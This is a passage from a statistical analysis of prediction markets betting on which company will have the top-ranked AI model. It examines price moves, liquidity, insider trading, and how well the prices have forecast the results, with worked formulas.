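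The effect on the year-end contract was smaller. Claude's price rose from 21% in early February to 48% in late March, and part of that rise may have had other causes. One day in first place was enough to win the other contract, but the year-end contract required Anthropic to be first on 31 December, after almost eleven months in which rivals could release better models.

The same release can decide one market and only improve a company's odds in another. A trader who reads that a new model has "sent Anthropic's odds to 85%" needs to know which market that figure comes from.

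### Reading causes into price moves

The price move around Opus 4.6 is easy to explain because the model's release and the changes in price and ranking all happened within three days. Many explanations for other price moves are much weaker. For example, Gemini's year-end price on Kalshi fell from 54% to 46% on 26 January 2026 and returned to 54% the next day. Octagon AI attributes the fall to a European Union investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, and the recovery to Google's use of Gemini 3 in its search summaries.

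The first explanation is hard to believe, because a scandal at xAI should have helped Google if it had any effect. Only about 153,000 contracts had traded by early February, so a simpler explanation is that one impatient trader sold into a thin order book and others bought the cheap contracts the next day.

Claude's rise from 4% to 14% on 8 January coincided with reports that Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. More money can pay for more computing power, and perhaps for a better model by December, but it's difficult to see why it would more than triple the company's chances. On 1 March, OpenAI's chance of leading at some point in 2026 rose from 58% to 67%. Octagon AI attributes this to a $110 billion funding round, which is doubtful for the same reason.

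News about a rival's model is usually more relevant. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, giving xAI a stronger model to beat, xAI's chance of leading at some point in the year fell from 57% to 48%. Only the timing links the fall to the release, and other news that day could have contributed.

Some releases change a company's odds only slightly. In October, Meta's chance of having the month's best model rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released its Muse Wonder models, according to 吳.

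### Leaks, delays and export controls

Traders often react to a model before its developer announces it. On 24 March 2026, they gave OpenAI a 58% chance of releasing GPT-5.5 by the end of April. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price later reached 89%, and 98.9% by 23 April, and attributes the last part of the rise to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A separate contract on an announcement by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week.

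Growing certainty about GPT-5.5's release date had little effect on OpenAI's year-end price, which was 14% in late March, 20% in early April and 17% in mid-May. Traders had already expected the model to come out before December. From a leak about the date, they could learn when they would be able to compare it with Anthropic's models, but very little about how well it would perform.

商傳媒 reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was struggling to meet internal performance targets. In March, traders had given Google only a 39.5% chance of releasing a Gemini 3.5 model by the end of June. Google's year-end price fell from 29% in early April to 12% in late July. The delay probably contributed to that fall, as did Anthropic's continued wins.

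A delay caused by weak results is worse news than one caused by, say, a shortage of chips, because it lowers the chance that the model will be good enough as well as the chance that it will arrive in time.

Governments can force a company to withdraw a model after its release. American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, the day after the June market's ranking check on 30 June. Anthropic won that market anyway because the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 was still in first place.

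Anthropic's older models therefore protected people who had bet on the company, which they couldn't have done if its lead had depended on a single model. The suspension also doesn't seem to have lowered Anthropic's year-end price for long, judging by its rivals' low prices four weeks after Fable 5 came back.

### Why the calendar matters

If a company can win only with a new model, its chance of winning is the product of two probabilities:

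P(wins) = P(new model arrives in time) × P(it ranks first at the check, if it arrives in time)

On 24 March 2026, traders gave OpenAI a 0.3% chance of winning March and a 28% chance of winning June. PredictMarketCap links the difference to GPT-5.5, which traders thought 89.3% likely to come out by the end of June. If OpenAI could win only with GPT-5.5, these prices imply about a 31% chance (28 ÷ 89.3) that the model would be first at the June check if it was out by then. If the chance of release had been only 45%, OpenAI's June price should have been about 14%, even with an equally good model.

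OpenAI's year-end price on Kalshi that day was 14%, half its 28% June price on Polymarket. Different traders and rules on the two exchanges may explain part of the gap. The June prices also added up to well over 100%, so OpenAI's 28% was probably too high. But a lower year-end price also makes sense, because Google and Anthropic would have six more months to respond to GPT-5.5.

An early release has time to collect votes, but it also gives rivals time to respond. The prices of three companies that had recently taken first place show how much this matters:

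| Company and model | Approximate time left | Year-end price |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | Over 9 months | 35% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 months | 48% |
| Google, Gemini 3 | 6 weeks | Over 91% |

Grok 3 would have been a much better bet if xAI had released it in late November. A rival that needs three months to finish its next model can threaten a company that leads in March, but by late November the rival has too little time left before the market closes. The comparison with Gemini 3 is not exact, because the models had different leads, the companies had different prospects, and Google already had several earlier wins when Gemini 3 came out.

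A release can also come too late for Arena to collect enough votes, and an AutoEval score doesn't count on Polymarket. A company that releases the world's best model on 30 December may therefore still lose a market decided the next day. A developer that wanted to win the bet would do best to release a week or two before the deadline, although there is no sign that any company plans its releases around Polymarket.

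Traders in markets that resolve at the end of the year have to follow release schedules as closely as model quality. Delaying a release from mid-December to mid-January makes little difference to most customers, but it can keep a company from winning the market.

### Who trades

Raab describes a growing group of people who make hundreds of trades a week on AI markets. They look for clues on social media, ranking sites and obscure parts of the internet. McCoy, a successful example, had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since the start of 2025 and made $170,000 from other traders, or about 5 cents for every dollar traded.

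Raab puts trading across AI prediction markets at about $20 million in the first part of August, and PYMNTS reports that Kalshi's volume on AI was ten times what it had been at the start of the year. By 19 August, Kalshi's 2025 year-end market had reached $7.4 million, far more than its monthly contracts attracted.

Many traders probably know little about the companies. The Deep View, a newsletter, points out that Polymarket and Kalshi advertise heavily to the general public. In December 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought by the end of 2026, and OpenAI a 29% chance. The newsletter cited these prices as a warning that the markets may not be very rational, since few buyers could afford either company.

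### How little money there can be

A long-dated market can have very little trading even when the month-end markets are busy. By 29 July 2026, people had traded only $29,700 on xAI's year-end contract on Polymarket. The July month-end market had a volume of $8.2 million across all companies. Orrery shows $1,000 of trading in the xAI contract in the 24 hours before 29 July. One wallet held about 18,700 of the contract's shares, more than the other nine wallets on the list of top holders combined.

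It takes little money to move a price in such conditions. In April 2026, about $1,778 was enough to shift a market on GPT-5.5's release by 5 points, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model Challenging Market Dynamics*. That market had a daily volume of about $17,000, far more than the xAI contract. A newspaper that reports a 5-point change as a shift in opinion may be describing one person's trades.

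Kalshi's 2026 year-end market was in better shape. It had reached $3.6 million by about mid-May, and Prediction Hunt lists these offers:

| Contract | Bid | Ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 57¢ | 59¢ | 58¢ |
| Gemini | 17¢ | 19¢ | 18¢ |
| ChatGPT | 16¢ | 18¢ | 17¢ |
| Grok | 5¢ | 7¢ | 6¢ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 2¢ | 4¢ | 3¢ |
| Total | 97¢ | 107¢ | 102¢ |

Buying Yes on all five would have cost $1.07 for a maximum payout of $1. Selling all five would have brought in only 97 cents. So neither trade guaranteed a profit, even though the midpoints added up to more than 100%.

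A gap of 2 cents between the buying and selling prices matters most for the companies least likely to win. Someone who bought Claude at 59 cents and sold at once would lose about 3%, but the same trade in Grok would lose 29%. A small change in Grok's prospects was therefore not worth trading on, and its price could stay slightly wrong for a long time.

### The cost of waiting

Traders also have to think about what else they could do with their money. Suppose an event has probability *p*, the contract pays after *T* years, and a trader could earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere. The most the trader should pay is

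*q* = *p* / (1 + *rT*)

In early February 2026, Kalshi's contract on LLaMA, Meta's older family of models, stood at 2 cents, and a No cost 99 cents. A trader who was certain that LLaMA would lose could make 1 cent on 99 by waiting almost eleven months. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a No that was certain to pay $1 after that wait was worth only about 96.5 cents. A contract on a company with no chance could therefore trade as high as about 3.5 cents before it became worthwhile to bet against it, unless the exchange paid interest on the money.

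A favourite's price is less sensitive to the cost of capital. In mid-May, a trader who thought Anthropic had a 60% chance should have been willing to pay 58.5 cents, only 1.5 cents below the estimate. The cost of capital can explain why so many outsiders are priced at 2% or 3% early in the year, but it can't explain much of a 20-point difference between two leading companies.

This may also be why so many traders prefer month-end markets. A correct bet on October pays out within a few weeks, and the trader can then bet again on November. A trader who bets in February on the December result has to wait until the end of the year, unless other traders come to agree and the price rises enough to sell early at a profit.

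### Millions on hopeless companies

In Polymarket's December 2025 market, Microsoft attracted $8.7 million, more than twice as much as Google, although it never had a realistic chance of winning. Polyguana lists smaller amounts for several companies with much better models, including $2.8 million for OpenAI, $2.6 million for Anthropic and $2.5 million for xAI.

The same thing happened in the smaller December market with style control on. Accrue shows $490,000 of trading for Mistral, $425,000 for the Chinese company Z.ai and $388,000 for Moonshot, but only $147,000 for Google and $91,000 for Anthropic. Trading had been less odd in August, when xAI had the most of the companies Accrue lists alongside OpenAI, with $1.7 million, followed by Google with $1.3 million.

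The way exchanges count volume could explain much of this. If Polymarket counts contracts at face value, and all the Microsoft trades took place at 0.1 cents, people betting on Microsoft spent only about $8,700. Volume also includes every trade since the market opened, so the same money can count many times.

People may have traded so many of these contracts because they used them like a savings account, buying No to earn a small return. This may have made sense early in the year, if Microsoft's price was a cent or two. It made little sense by December, when Tencent's contract was at 0.05 cents and a No earned about 0.05% for the month, or 0.6% a year.

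Locked-up capital is a more convincing explanation. Someone who had held a No on Microsoft for months might have wanted the money back before 31 December. Selling at 99.9 cents gave up almost nothing, and the buyer only had to wait a few weeks for the payout. Each sale would add to the volume even though neither person had changed their mind about Microsoft.

Some traders may also have traded just to generate volume, perhaps because they received rewards for trading or hoped to receive them later. This is cheapest in contracts on companies with almost no chance of winning. Tencent's bid and ask were 0.1 cents apart, so buying 10,000 shares and selling them again would cost about $10 and add as much as $20,000 to the volume. With a gap of 2 cents, the same trades would cost $200. News about Tencent was also very unlikely to move the price between the purchase and the sale.

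These explanations fit the pattern, but the public totals don't show how much each one contributed. In any case, the $8.7 million isn't evidence that traders thought Microsoft had a serious chance.

### Suspected insiders

Employees of AI companies know some of what other traders are trying to guess. In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The bets added to suspicions that some successful accounts belong to people with private information about companies such as OpenAI and Google.

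There had been similar talk before GPT-5, when new accounts made large bets on its release date. Digital Money Box mentions speculation that these traders were insiders, but offers no proof.

Profits alone are weak evidence of insider trading, because somebody profits whatever the outcome. The timing and size of a bet are stronger evidence, especially if the account is new and has bet on nothing else. Even then, the trader may have noticed a leak that others missed. The Deep View doubted that anything improper had happened in December, since an OpenAI employee would be risking a very valuable job for a few thousand dollars. That argument is weaker if the employee doesn't expect to get caught, and Polymarket's public trading records show wallets and pseudonyms, not names.

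The Information reports that more companies are making sure their rules against trading stocks on confidential information also cover prediction markets. Some companies also want to learn what their employees know. According to The Deep View, Google and Anthropic have both built internal markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project.

### Whether inside information helps

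Some supporters of prediction markets want insiders to trade. If a market gives a 60% chance of a release this week, and an engineer who knows the date buys until the price reaches 95%, everyone else gets a better forecast several days early. On this view, a ban on insider trading protects other traders but leaves people who only want to read the price with a less accurate forecast.

The argument against insider trading is partly about fairness and partly about its effect on the market. Suppose Yes and No are equally likely, and one trader in ten knows the answer. The other nine buy or sell at random. Out of 100 traders, 55 will buy if the answer is Yes (all ten insiders and half of the other 90), but 45 will buy if it is No. Someone who sells a Yes therefore faces a 55% chance that it will pay out, and must ask at least 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, nobody should bid more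 than 45 cents.

In this example, insiders create a 10-cent gap between the bid and the ask, and ordinary traders pay for it. Without insiders, competition could push both prices close to 50 cents. A wide gap discourages people who have done careful research but don't know the answer, and their trades keep the price sensible during the months when no insider is active.

An insider may also be able to change the outcome. An employee with a large bet on a release by the 13th has a reason to argue for shipping the model by then, even if it isn't ready. An employee who has bet against the employer could profit by delaying the release.

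How much an insider's trades improve a market's accuracy depends on the question. An OpenAI engineer may know the release date of the next GPT model, and in a market on that date, this one trader can move the price close to the correct answer. In a year-end market on the best model, the same engineer may know a private Arena rating but still has to guess what Google and Anthropic will have ready in December.

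## How accurate the prices have been

On 26 December 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June, according to The Deep View. Anthropic won both markets. Two misses aren't enough to show whether the prices were wrong, because a company with a true chance of 74% still loses about one time in four.

### Scoring a forecast

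A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, for example if those given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This standard is fairly easy to meet. Google won seven of Polymarket's 15 month-end markets from August 2025 to October 2026, so someone who gave it a 47% chance every month would have been well calibrated, even though those forecasts couldn't have helped anyone tell which months Google would win.

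The Brier score also rewards forecasts for separating the winners from the losers. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability given to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst scores 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting, notes that someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

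A forecaster can't improve this score on average by exaggerating. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only if *q* equals *p*. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from luck, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can't reduce it.

### The missed forecasts of December 2025

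Google lost both markets, so its contracts score 0.74² = 0.55 for March and 0.65² = 0.42 for June. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 on each. But even if 74% was the right probability for March, the average score would have been 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19, only a little better than 0.25, and there would have been a 26% chance of scoring 0.55.

The forecast for March looks worse when it is scored on all the listed companies. A copy of Polymarket's page for the March market, saved on 12 January 2026, shows Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. Traders were too confident in Google and ranked Anthropic, the eventual winner, fourth. Anyone who bought Anthropic at 3.6 cents and held until the market resolved made about 28 times their money. The squared errors for all 11 companies add up to 1.57. Giving each company the same chance would have scored better, at 0.91.

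Those prices were based on very little trading. The March market's volume was $253,521 at that point, less than 2% of the $16.2 million it eventually reached.

The two misses were also closely related, so they count as closer to one surprise than two. Anthropic took the lead in February and kept it past June, so a single change of leader decided both markets. If the prices had been correct and the March and June results independent, Google would have lost both about 9% of the time (0.26 × 0.35). If a Google loss in March always meant another in June, the chance of losing both would have been 26%.

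### What large studies have found

Le measured calibration across many subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le fitted an equation that turns a price *p* into the probability that the event actually happened:

log(true odds) = *a* + *b* × log(odds implied by *p*)

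A price of 70 cents implies odds of 70 to 30. If *a* is zero and the slope *b* is 1, prices need no correction. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Under 1 hour before closing | 1–2 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
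| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices are the least reliable. Their slope is 1.83, which means a political contract at 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. In most subjects, prices are also too close to 50% when the result is more than a month away.

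In political markets on Kalshi, larger trades were made at less accurate prices. The slope is 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. Le did not find a reliable effect of this kind on Polymarket, and there was hardly any in markets on other subjects.

Le's comparison of six subjects does not include technology. On Polymarket, technology launches are part of an "Other" group that makes up 42.5% of the markets, and Le excludes that group. Le also excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where AI month-end markets often trade in their final week.

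Correcting AI prices with these slopes would therefore be risky. The slopes for forecasts more than a month ahead would change Google's 74% for March to anything from 73% to 86%. All but one of them would have raised Google's chance and made the error larger.

Prices in one category can be less well calibrated than prices in another and still have a better Brier score. In Le's data, political prices differ from the observed frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.8 points for sports. Yet politics has the better Brier score, 0.119 compared with 0.185, because its prices separate winners from losers more clearly.

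The best-known comparison of prediction markets with other forecasters comes from elections. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored forecasts of the 2024 presidential race, partly with data that Kalshi supplied. Four markets with no cap on bets, including Kalshi, had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, where lower is better. Three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

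Those scores for the national race all depend on one result. Traders had given Donald Trump a higher chance than the models did, and he won, so the markets were bound to score better. Kalshi also beat the models from FiveThirtyEight and The Economist across 19 Senate races, which is more persuasive evidence.

Crane and Strumpf found an exception that may matter for AI. In 24 House races, where traders had bet less than $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241 and FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192. Polymarket's March market on AI had attracted about the same amount by mid-January.

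It can be hard to profit from pricing errors. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, in markets that included some on AI model rankings. The models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, lost between 16% and 31%. This is weak evidence that the prices were accurate, because fees, wide spreads and poor timing can cause losses that large, and newer models might do better.

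### Overpriced long shots

People who bet on unlikely outcomes tend to lose more of their money than people who bet on likely ones, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They report technology separately, with 3,656 resolved contracts. The table shows what buyers would have gained or lost by holding their contracts until the end:

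| Contracts | How the average is taken | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | Each contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| All subjects | Each dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Technology | Each contract counts equally | −20.7% | +0.8% |
| Technology | Each dollar counts equally | −18.9% | +0.8% |

A loss of 20% means a technology contract bought for 5 cents pays out about 4% of the time. That is a large loss for the buyer, but as a forecast the price is off by only one percentage point. A favourite bought at 95 cents pays out nearly 96% of the time.

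The technology losses are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from −36% to −6% when each contract counts equally, and from −42% to +4% when each dollar counts equally. The technology category also includes questions about release dates and company valuations, so the result for model rankings alone could differ.

The result for all subjects reverses when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe group contracts by event and count each event equally, with long shots gaining 4.1%. Long shots tend to have worse returns in events with many contracts, and month-end AI markets have many. Polymarket listed 11 companies for March 2026, only one of which could win.

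The losses look larger on Kalshi. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. Buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Prices became more accurate on each of a contract's last ten days, with the biggest improvement on the final day. The study has no separate category for technology.

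The bias may arise partly because people prefer to bet that something will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that, across 41.6 million Kalshi trades, traders bought too many Yes contracts in markets that mostly resolved to No.

The cost of waiting for a payout could also keep long shots overpriced, but it is probably not the whole explanation. In some events, Polymarket reduces this cost by letting traders use the same collateral for several outcomes that can't all happen. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long-shot buyers lost no less in those events.

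Outsiders look especially overpriced in Polymarket's 2026 market on which companies will reach first place at any time in the year. The prices of eleven companies, from ByteDance at 15% to Meituan at 7%, add up to 111%, although none of them has won a month-end market with a known result. However, those prices were based on very little trading.

### A scorecard for the AI markets

The table below scores the favourite's contract in the AI markets, using the available prices closest to 90, 30 and 7 days before resolution. Most of the prices appear in earlier sections. The May price and the June price at 35 days come from Struct, and the July price comes from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of July?* The dates for these three prices are when someone saved a copy of the page, so the prices could be slightly older.

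| Market | Days before resolution | Favourite | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | 125 | Google, 66% | Won | 0.12 |
| Mar 2026 | 95 | Google, 74% | Lost | 0.55 |
| Jun 2026 | 98 | Anthropic, 56.7% | Won | 0.19 |
| Jan 2025 | 28 | Google, 83% | Won | 0.03 |
| Dec 2025 (Kalshi) | About 42 | Google, 91% | Won | 0.01 |
| Jun 2026 | 35 | Anthropic, 76% | Won | 0.06 |
| Jul 2026 | 47 | Anthropic, 84% | Won | 0.03 |
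| Oct 2026 | About 16 | Google, 70% | Won | 0.09 |
| Mar 2026 | 7 | Anthropic, 97% | Won | 0.00 |
| Apr 2026 | 4 | Anthropic, 91% | Won | 0.01 |
| May 2026 | 5 | Anthropic, 99% | Won | 0.00 |

Two simple rules make useful comparisons. The first gives the incumbent a 100% chance of staying first. The second gives Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI a 25% chance each. These are the average scores on the same contracts:

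| Time before resolution | Forecasts | Prices | Incumbent stays first | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 days | 3 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| About 30 days | 5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.56 |
| About 7 days | 3 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.56 |

Prices beat both rules at about 90 days, but with only three forecasts that could easily be luck. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the prices and both rules. Adding the December forecast for June, made 186 days ahead, raises the prices' average to 0.32 and the incumbent rule's to 0.50, while equal odds improves to 0.31, slightly better than the prices.

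The incumbent rule scored perfectly at the two shorter distances, so no set of prices could have beaten it there. In every row of the scorecard, the traders' favourite was the incumbent, or very probably was, so the prices and the rule differed only in the probability they gave that company. Prices can be more useful than the rule only if traders foresee a change of leader, and none of these 11 forecasts shows them doing so.

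They did briefly abandon the incumbent in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but Google won that month's market anyway.

The scorecard has no price from a month before either of the two hardest markets, February and October 2026, when the incumbent lost. The October price in the table dates from after Google had taken the lead. The missing prices make the 30-day scores look much better than they should. Across all 14 monthly steps since August 2025, the incumbent rule was wrong twice, so its true score is 2/14, or 0.14. Giving the incumbent an 86% chance every time would have scored 0.12.

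If traders' prices scored 0.04 on average in the 12 quiet months, they could have averaged up to about 0.62 in the other two and still matched that 0.12. To do so, traders would have needed to price the two losing incumbents at no more than about 79% a month ahead. The prices that would show whether they did are missing.

The scorecard also has nothing for August to November 2025, or for January, February, August or September 2026, and it has only one price from before August 2025. Some prices are midpoints, and the June price at 98 days comes from a set of prices that added up to 116%. Normalising those prices would lower Anthropic to 49% and worsen the score from 0.19 to 0.26. Polymarket's public trades and the trade records Kalshi provides to registered users could fill the gaps.

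### Why 15 results are so few

Even a complete scorecard would provide little evidence of the prices' accuracy so far, because the 15 monthly results from August 2025 to October 2026 form only three stretches of leadership. Google won the first six months, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won the last.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost when each result resembles the one before. For *n* results with a correlation of *r* between neighbours, the equivalent number of independent results is roughly

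*n* × (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

The winner stayed the same in 12 of 14 month-to-month steps. If Google and Anthropic were equally likely to lose the lead in any month, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between consecutive results, and the 15 results carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. This estimate is rough because the winner changed only twice, but the effective number of independent results is much closer to three than to 15.

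Treating forecasts as separate tests of accuracy is most misleading when they overlap in time. In December 2025, traders could bet on which company would lead at the end of January, February, March and June. Anthropic took the lead in February, so any forecasts favouring Google for the last three dates were wrong for the same reason. A table with a separate row for each would show that one surprise as three errors.

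Le had the same problem on a much larger scale. Many of the trades in that study were bets on the same event, and accounting for this made the statistical errors about 50 times as large as they were when every trade was treated as independent. Roughly half the differences between Le's slopes were noise.

Forecasts from the last week overlap less, but they also provide little evidence of accuracy, because favourites can easily win many times in a row even if their prices are somewhat too high. If favourites priced at 97% a week before each market closes really have a 97% chance, they will win 15 times in a row 63% of the time. If their true chance is only 92%, they will still do so 29% of the time. Ruling out a true chance of 90% at the usual 5% level would take 29 wins in a row, or almost two and a half years of monthly markets.

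### Whether the prices moved too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) describes another test, which checks whether someone changes their mind too much. It uses only the sequence of probabilities, so it doesn't depend on who won. People who keep making large revisions should, on average, become more certain. If they don't, they are probably reacting to noise.

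The measure of movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. For a well-calibrated price that starts at *p* and ends at 0 or 1, this sum should average *p*(1 − *p*).

If a price is right on average, its expected next change is zero. The expected square of that change is then the expected square of the next price minus the square of the current one. When we add these differences over the life of the market, all the terms cancel except the squares of the first and last prices. The last price is 1 or 0, so it equals its own square, and its average is the first price, *p*. The expected sum of the squared changes is therefore *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*).

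In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a bet that two coin tosses will both be heads. The chance starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, and the squared changes add up to 5/16 in both cases. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0%, for a total of 1/16. The average over the four possible results is 3/16, the same as 0.25 × 0.75.

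If a price jumps straight from *p* to the result, the sum of its squared changes equals its Brier score. The two measures differ when the price moves several times before reaching the result, as it almost always does.

Anthropic's 2026 year-end contract was priced at 48% on Kalshi on 24 March, so its benchmark is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25. The next recorded prices were 41%, 58%, 67% and, by the end of July, about 74%. The 67% comes from a copy of Polymarket's page for its year-end market saved on 14 June. The squares of the four changes add up to only about 0.05.

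The market has not resolved yet. If the price has no more swings before it does, a final move from 74% to 100% would bring the total to 0.11 if Anthropic wins, and a fall from 74% to 0 would bring it to 0.59 if Anthropic loses. The first total is less than half the benchmark, and the second is more than twice it.

Neither result would prove anything about the traders, because the benchmark is an average over many markets. For a price that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin proved that a total above 2.69 in a single market is enough to reject good calibration with 95% confidence. Their simulations suggest that a total above about 1.31 is enough. Anthropic's price would need about five more swings between 25% and 75% to reach 1.31. A very low total in a single market is never enough to reject good calibration.

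Combining many markets makes the test much stronger, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend the combined test only when the total movement is at least 3. A market contributes at most 0.25 on average, so three stretches of leadership are not enough. The test would need at least 12 markets, and more if they tend to move together.

The available prices are also too sparse and come from two exchanges. The switch from Kalshi to Polymarket after May could have added movement that didn't come from trading on either exchange. Daily prices would have a different problem, because short-lived errors add to the total. When Google's year-end price fell from 54% to 46% in January and recovered the next day, the round trip added 0.013. Twenty such round trips would reach the benchmark of 0.25 without any lasting change in opinion.

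Google's price for the end of 2025 started the year at 36% on Polymarket, which gives a benchmark of 0.23. The later prices come from Kalshi, where Google was somewhere below 35% in March, then at nearly 50%, 59% and over 91% before it won. If the March price was 30%, the squared changes in Google's recorded price add up to about 0.16, which is less than the benchmark even though the favourite on Kalshi changed at least twice.

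In other fields, Augenblick and Rabin found that more than 3,000 people forecasting world events changed their minds 20% too much on average. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

A market's total price movement could look normal even if traders make mistakes, because overreactions add movement and underreactions reduce it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Traders in AI markets might do the same, moving a price too far on a funding rumour and not far enough on a new model's first Arena score.

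Price reversals are common even when prices are right. Suppose a well-calibrated price is at 74% and moves in small steps. It must either rise to 100% or fall to 50% first. If the chance of falling to 50% is *h*, the average has to stay at 74%:

50*h* + 100(1 − *h*) = 74

This gives *h* = 52%, so a favourite at 74% should drop to an even chance about half the time, and half of those that drop should go on to lose. For a favourite at 65%, like Google in the June 2026 market, the chance of falling to 50% is 70%. These figures can be lower if the price moves in big jumps, but not below the favourite's chance of losing, which is 26% for the first and 35% for the second.

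Price reversals alone don't show that the traders were irrational. Predictable reversals would be better evidence, for example if a company's price usually rose on the day it released a model and fell back over the next few weeks. Checking this would require daily prices around many releases.

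## What past changes of leader imply about the future

The winner changed in two of the 14 monthly steps from August 2025 to October 2026, which implies about a 14% chance of a change each month. With a few assumptions, that rate can be used to estimate how long a company is likely to stay in first place.

### A constant monthly chance

Call the monthly chance of a change *h*. A company that is first at one check is first again at the next with probability 1 − *h*, or 0.857. If *h* stays constant and each month is independent of the others, the probabilities multiply:

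P(first at all of the next *n* checks) = (1 − *h*)^*n*

The chance of winning every month-end for a year is 0.857^12, or about 16%. For two years it is 0.857^24, or about 2.5%, and for five years it is about 1 in 10,000. The average lead would last 1/*h*, or seven months.

These figures are very uncertain because they rest on only two changes of leader. A 95% interval for *h* runs from about 2% to 43%. At the low end, the chance of two or more changes in 14 steps would be 2.5%, and at the high end, the chance of two or fewer would be 2.5%. The leader's chance of winning every month-end for two years is about 65% at the low end and almost zero at the high end.

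The longer record of winners narrows the range somewhat:

| Record | Changes | Monthly chance (95% interval) | First at every check for two years (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 – Oct 2026 | 2 in 14 steps | 14% (2–43%) | 2.5% (0–65%) |
| Dec 2024 – Oct 2026, with Google as winner in the doubtful months | 4 in 22 steps | 18% (5–40%) | 0.8% (0–28%) |
| Dec 2024 – Oct 2026, without steps into or out of the doubtful months | 4 in 17 steps | 24% (7–50%) | 0.2% (0–18%) |

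A two-year run looks unlikely on all three versions of the record, though the shortest version is also consistent with a probability above 50%.

Uncertainty about *h* also makes long leads more likely than the central estimate suggests. Suppose that, before looking at the record, every value of *h* from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible. Weighting each value by how well it explains two changes in 14 steps gives an average chance of a two-year run of

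(13 × 14 × 15) / (37 × 38 × 39) = 5.0%

That is twice the 2.5% from the simple calculation. For five years, the same method gives 0.7% instead of 0.01%. The difference comes from the low values of *h*, because a very long lead has little chance at higher values.

### Keeping the lead and regaining it

A company can lose first place and win it back, so its chance of being first on a distant date is higher than its chance of leading continuously until then. In Manifold's question about Google, every later date resolved to No once another company led. xAI's lead in February 2025 therefore ended Google's chances on Manifold, but Google won again on Polymarket at the end of March.

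xAI had the opposite experience. It won February's month-end market but lost the side market on staying first without a break until 31 March. The side market had 142 traders and a volume of $68,000, according to Struct.

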